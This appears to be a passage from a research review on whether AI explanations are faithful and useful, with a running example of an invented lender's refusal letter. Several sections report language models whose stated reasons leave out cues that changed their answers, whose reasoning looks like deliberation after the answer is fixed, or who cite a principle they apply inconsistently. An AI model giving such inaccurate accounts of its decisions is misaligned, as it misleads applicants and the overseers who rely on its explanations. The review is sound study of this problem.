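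Across models and tasks, the unmentioned factors shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 points. The models did mention many other influential factors in their reasons. They varied in how often they mentioned the same factor. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The method can miss factors that nobody proposes, and an edit may change more than the factor it targets.

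Siegel and colleagues used a simpler edit, inserting random adjectives and adverbs. One text described a man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. When they inserted "greyish" before "building", Qwen2.5-72B's probability that the text implied the man was outdoors rose from 0.2% to 93.8%, but the model never mentioned the word in its reasons.

A model could pass this test by repeating the whole case in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the label and whether the reasons mention it. Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change the label, and the reasons mention 10 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 that don't. The correlation is then 0.42. If the reasons mention half the words in each group, the correlation is 0. Among the 75 models tested, larger models within a family generally gave more faithful explanations.

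*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applied the idea to about 5,300 pairs of pictures, made by using an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack. For eight models, the researchers correlated the change in the label probabilities with whether the model's reasons mentioned the object. On two datasets, the average correlations were 0.30 and 0.26 for reasons written after the label, and 0.20 and 0.13 for reasons written before it. Every model had a higher correlation when it wrote its reasons after the label. As a control on one model, the researchers had the editor reproduce the picture without removing anything, and the probabilities changed much less.

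Writing the reasons first therefore did not make them more informative about what mattered in the picture. The length of the reasons may explain part of the difference, since Siegel and colleagues found that such correlations are higher for concise reasons when few of the changes affect the label.

### Planting an irrelevant cue

In another test, the researcher adds a cue that should not matter and, if the answer changes, checks whether the model's stated reasons include the cue. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that such cues, including suggested answers, often changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a cue had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

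*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight reasoning models. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, which included someone's opinion and information supposedly taken from the file's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. An applicant who received only the final answer would therefore miss most of these acknowledgements.

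These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three detectors to the same 10,276 switched answers. A keyword search gave an overall rate of 74.4%, a search backed by a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the panel-backed search found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%, because Claude had to judge whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with one of these two detectors and seventh with the other. Rates from studies that use different detectors are therefore not comparable.

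Failing this test proves that the model's stated reasons left out something that changed its answer, but passing it shows only that the model reported the planted cue. The rest of the explanation may still be wrong. The test also works only when the model follows the cue, which better models do less often.

### Altering the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a label depends on the reasons given before it by changing or shortening those reasons. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

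Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at successive points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from the models' activations, and had a separate language model judge whether the text so far had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the forced answers and the probes' predictions often matched the final answer from the start, long before the separate model could identify an answer in the text. In these cases, the rest of the reasoning read like deliberation, even though the model would already have given the same answer if stopped.

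On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, the accuracy of all three methods rose gradually, so the reasoning seemed to help produce the answer. The researchers measured the gap between the rates at which the forced answers and the reader improved, with 0 meaning that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.505 on the recall questions and 0.010 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.334 and 0.185. Sorting simple messages may be more like answering the recall questions than the science questions.

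If altering the chain of thought changes the label, the label depends on that text, but the text may still omit what led the model to write it. If the label stays the same, the altered part was unnecessary for the label but may still be true. Inserting mistakes also creates text that the model might never have written, just as activation patching can put a network into a state that no real case produces.

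### Predicting new labels from the text

A simulation test checks whether an explanation lets someone predict what the model will do on new inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two-way classification tasks such as diagnosing heart disease or predicting income. Five other language models then predicted each model's label for a similar case, first from its original label alone and then with its reasons as well. The similar cases came from real data and usually differed from the original in at most two features. The researchers measured the gain as

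gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that the reasons remove. If they raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the reasons raised accuracy for every model, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Any sensible explanation might help a reader, whoever wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's reasons with those of a different model that had given the same label. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. A model's own reasons seem to contain some information that another model's reasons lack. But the other model's reasons provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it is weak evidence that models can report on their own processing.

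Despite the average gain, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong label. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Gains averaged 6.0% on such dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes.

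*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations, partly because language models are so sensitive to small changes in input that comparisons between similar inputs are unreliable. Randomness accounts for some failures. Even a predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely label would achieve a gain of 77.8% rather than 100%, but the actual gain was 35.6%.

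*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which used yes-or-no questions and older models such as GPT-4, found little difference between reasons written before the label and reasons written after it. Reasons written first raised a weaker judge model's accuracy in predicting the model's behavior by 30.2 percentage points, and reasons written afterwards raised it by 31.5. For a stronger judge, the increases were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Human participants also predicted better with the reasons.

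Predictions based on a model's stated reasons can be accurate even when those reasons are wrong about the cause, because a feature correlated with the real cause can predict the classification equally well.

### Training and checking the reasons

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to train two 8-billion-parameter models to disclose what had changed their decisions. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into each case, then rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the label and for leaving it out if it had not. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the label and the model's mention of it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a task left out of training. The improvement carried over only weakly, if at all, from one kind of insertion to the other.

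In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models only to predict which insertions would change their labels. The models learned to do this but still seldom mentioned those insertions in their reasons. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on one-word explanations derived from an attribution method. This generally made their explanations more faithful, with some evidence of improvement on new classification tasks and in longer explanations.

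Developers can also check each claim in an explanation before anyone reads it. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a language model explaining a separate program that plays a survival game. The system splits a draft explanation into claims, edits the game state to test the doubtful ones, and removes or rewrites any that the program's behaviour contradicts. In a simulation test on 41 scenarios, the checks raised the share of correct predictions from 0.17 to 0.46. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft instead gave 0.18. All three versions scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency.

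The lender could check its language model's letters in the same way. Before telling the applicant that the missed payment and high credit use led to the refusal, it would remove each from the file in turn and run the model again. It would do the same with the move, which the letter doesn't mention.

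## Testing explanations with the people who use them

The applicant may misread the lender's letter even if every statement in it is true of the model. If the letter says that her recent move added a point to her score, she may wrongly conclude that she would have got the loan if she hadn't moved. The lender can only find out how many people make that mistake by testing the letter on readers.

Researchers seldom run such tests. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and identified only 128, or 0.7%, that had tested a method on people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" but not for the common phrase "user study". They point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share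 to only 7%. An earlier survey they cite found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included a user evaluation.

Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and many researchers simply asked participants whether the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously flawed alternative.

In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood individual features, then trained models on the five best-understood of the ten most useful features. They judged the resulting explanations more understandable "at face value" but left testing them on users to later work.

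### Designing a test

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, because a tester can observe what people can do. They describe six: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening to change the result, explaining the system, and designing one. The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but people don't always acquire them in this order. Someone may be able to explain how a hiring program ranked a candidate without knowing enough about the job to judge the ranking.

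A tester should first decide what the person needs to be able to do after reading the explanation. For the invented credit model, the tasks might be these.

| Ability | Task |
|---|---|
| Predict the model | Say whether the lender would have approved the applicant if she had not moved |
| Spot an error | Compare the letter with her bank statements and find the payment that was not hers |
| Decide when to rely on the model | As a loan officer, accept or overrule the program's advice on a set of files |
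| Object | Write to the lender with a ground that could reverse the refusal |

People who want to object to a decision may also need to know whether it is justified. Speith and colleagues note that if the relevance of the information behind a rejection isn't obvious, a job applicant also needs to know the employer's reasons for using it.

If one group sees a program's advice with an explanation, the control group should see the same advice without one. Many experimenters have instead used people working alone as the comparison. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that provided explanations. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying its answers.

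The test also needs cases in which the model is wrong, and the tester should report results for these separately. A loan officer who always follows a program that is right 80% of the time will be right 80% of the time, even if she reads none of the explanations.

Finally, the tester should measure performance separately from satisfaction and trust. Speith and colleagues argue that people's reports of their own understanding can't show whether they actually understand or only feel that they do. They suggest asking people to make predictions on several altered cases, which helps rule out lucky guesses, and to restate the explanation in their own words, which helps rule out parroting. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, recommend combining prediction tasks with follow-up interviews. They also want researchers to report participants, instructions, tasks,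 measures and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do.

### A question about the recent move

Suppose the invented lender recruits 200 people and randomly divides them into two groups. Everyone reads that the lender refused an applicant with a missed payment, high credit use and a recent move. The second group also reads that her score was 4 and that the recent move added one point. Both groups then say whether they think the lender would have approved her if she had not moved.

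The correct answer is no, because the lender refuses anyone with a score of 3 or more. Suppose 40 of the 100 people in the control group expect approval, compared with 55 of the 100 who read about the points. Then a true statement has made readers worse at predicting the model. The gap of 15 percentage points is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the lender had asked only whether the letter was clear, it might have missed the problem.

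A third group could also learn that refusals start at 3. These readers can subtract one point from four and see that the applicant would still have been refused. But getting this answer right doesn't prove that they understand the formula. A reader who also learns the Shapley values of 1.5, 1.5 and 1 can add up the values for each applicant's features and predict the correct decision for all eight possible applicants, even though some of her scores will be wrong.

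The tester therefore has to ask readers for scores as well as decisions to find out whether they know that the missed payment and the high credit use count only when they occur together. The question about the move tests an explanation of which features mattered, and the question about the score tests an explanation of why the model has its structure.

### Readable models and their mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people use a model whose formula they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple weighted sum that predicted a price, so it was not a classifier.

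All participants saw the same apartments and, with one deliberate exception, the same predictions. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others, and some could see its formula while others saw only its output. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, another group worked without a model.

The people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, so showing it helped answer the structure question. They reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw eight features and no formula, but did not follow its predictions more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's price than by adjusting it.

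The researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms to see whether people could spot a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

The remaining experiments suggest that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't. A lender that gives its loan officers a readable model might therefore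 ask for their own judgement before showing them the model's, or flag unusual files.

### Finding a shortcut

The best-known test of whether an explanation exposes a faulty model comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, so the classifier learned to label snowy pictures "wolf".

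The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which marked the regions that had mattered, and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
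|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This experiment tests whether explanations help people identify which features mattered, and they seem to have helped. However, it had no separate control group, so some students might have thought of snow on a second look anyway. The students also saw only a bad classifier, so a student who distrusted every classifier would have passed.

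Another experiment in the same paper avoids the second problem by asking people to choose between two classifiers. The first, the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers, was right on 94.0% of test messages but only 57.3% of pages from new websites. The second was right on 88.6% and 69.0%. Online workers without training in machine learning were good at choosing the second classifier from explanations of a few messages, although the first scored higher on the test messages. Workers also improved the first classifier by marking words for deletion over three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total.

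Experts did less well in a more realistic test. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with predictions from standard models and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half also saw heat maps as explanations. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density.

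| Help from AI | Change from the clinicians' baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps lost 2.3 points less accuracy than those who did not, but the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have undone more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse, but they did not bring clinicians back to their baseline accuracy.

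Differences between the two experiments could explain why the students did better. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students directly how the classifier worked, and snow is easy to recognise and name. The clinicians were busy diagnosing patients. Their heat maps showed which parts of the image affected the model's output, but they had to work out for themselves that the model was using bone density as a sign of age. They also had to use the explanation to decide whether to believe a diagnosis, which is a different task from identifying which features mattered.

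Neither experiment fully tests whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. Twelve of the students had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation, and Jabbour and colleagues measured diagnoses, not whether clinicians identified the fault. A stricter test would mix faulty and sound models, give participants no hint of what to look for, and count false alarms as well as faults found. Even then, naming a feature may not reveal the fault. A reader could learn that the credit model uses recent moves and find that reasonable, although the weight came from bad records.

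### Accepting and rejecting advice

When a program advises a person who makes the final decision, the person can make two kinds of mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In many recent experiments, people decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards, which shows whether the advice changed their decision.

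Suppose a loan officer at the invented lender reviews 100 files this way. In 20 of them she is wrong at first and the program is right, and she switches to the correct answer in 15. In 10 others she is right at first and the program is wrong, and she keeps her correct answer in only 4. The advice has corrected 15 mistakes and caused 6, a net gain of 9. With explanations, she might switch correctly in 18 files and keep her correct answer in only 1, so the advice would correct 18 mistakes and cause 9. Her overall accuracy would be the same, although she would now follow the program in nearly every file where they disagreed.

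Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The control group saw the AI's answer and confidence. The other groups also saw explanations, which for reviews were highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or an expert.

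On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw LIME's explanation reached 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence in any of the tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations made people more accurate even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes.

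People's ratings of the AI's help did not match their accuracy. On beer reviews, 70% of participants found the help useful when it came with an expert's explanations, which also gave reasons for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. When participants saw only the AI's confidence, 57% found it useful.

The highlighted words in this experiment showed which features mattered. For the logic questions, the explanations were short arguments that the researchers adapted from a test-preparation book or wrote themselves. These arguments addressed whether an answer was justified, since they gave reasons for it without describing how the AI had reached it. People found them persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

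### Newer evidence

Later work mostly agrees that an AI's advice helps people more than its explanations do. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) combines the results of earlier experiments on classification tasks. Support from an AI with explanations improved people's performance, but the explanations were not the main cause. A further meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 4,589 participants and compares explained AI support with unaided decisions. That comparison alone can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the advice.

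A systematic review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for understandability and trust, but the study was only a survey, so it does not show that the heat maps improved diagnoses.

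Explanations that people like can also make over-reliance worse. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explains an AI's advice in conversation. Over-reliance increased, which may be partly because people trusted the system more, found the explanations more useful and felt they understood the system better. People who trusted the system more, or found its explanations more useful, were more likely to switch to its correct answers but less likely to reject its wrong ones. These correlations don't prove that trust caused the mistakes.

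### When people check the advice

Some changes do reduce over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. They report that feature-based and example-based explanations had no effect on whether people relied on AI appropriately. Appropriate reliance improved with second opinions, methods that made people think before accepting advice, and an intervention on cognitive effort. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so they are more likely to check an AI's judgement of an email to their boss than of a stranger's tweet.

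This account suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer less work than doing the task from scratch. In the beer experiment, participants could not tell from a few highlighted words whether the AI had misjudged a review. They had to read the whole review, and by then they no longer needed the AI. A loan officer who learns only that a missed payment contributed 1.5 points has a similar problem. If the explanation also includes the account number and date of that payment, she can quickly check whether it belongs to the applicant.

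The size of this effect for working loan officers is uncertain. Twenty of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. The experiments also differed in task difficulty and in how much participants stood to lose from a mistake, so their results are hard to compare.

Explaining the model in advance may work better than explaining each answer. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made repeated predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Some first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic, which partly answers why the model has its structure. These experts became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. They were deciding whether to delegate a task, whereas the participants in the beer experiment were shown an answer and a persuasive case for it.

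### Testing whether people can object

No participant in the wolf, apartment, beer-review or clinical experiments was asked to contest a decision, which is what the invented applicant most needs to do. The lender could test this by giving each participant a refusal letter and a set of bank statements. For half of the participants, the missed payment cited in the letter would belong to another customer. Participants would decide whether to object and write down their reasons.

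The control group would receive a letter that only announces the refusal, along with the same statements. The lender would count how many people in each group found the wrong payment and how many objected when the file was correct. It should count objections to the recent move separately, because correcting that record would not change the decision. Some participants could also receive the lender's default rates and lending policy. This would test whether an answer to the justification question helps them raise better objections or merely persuades them to accept the refusal.
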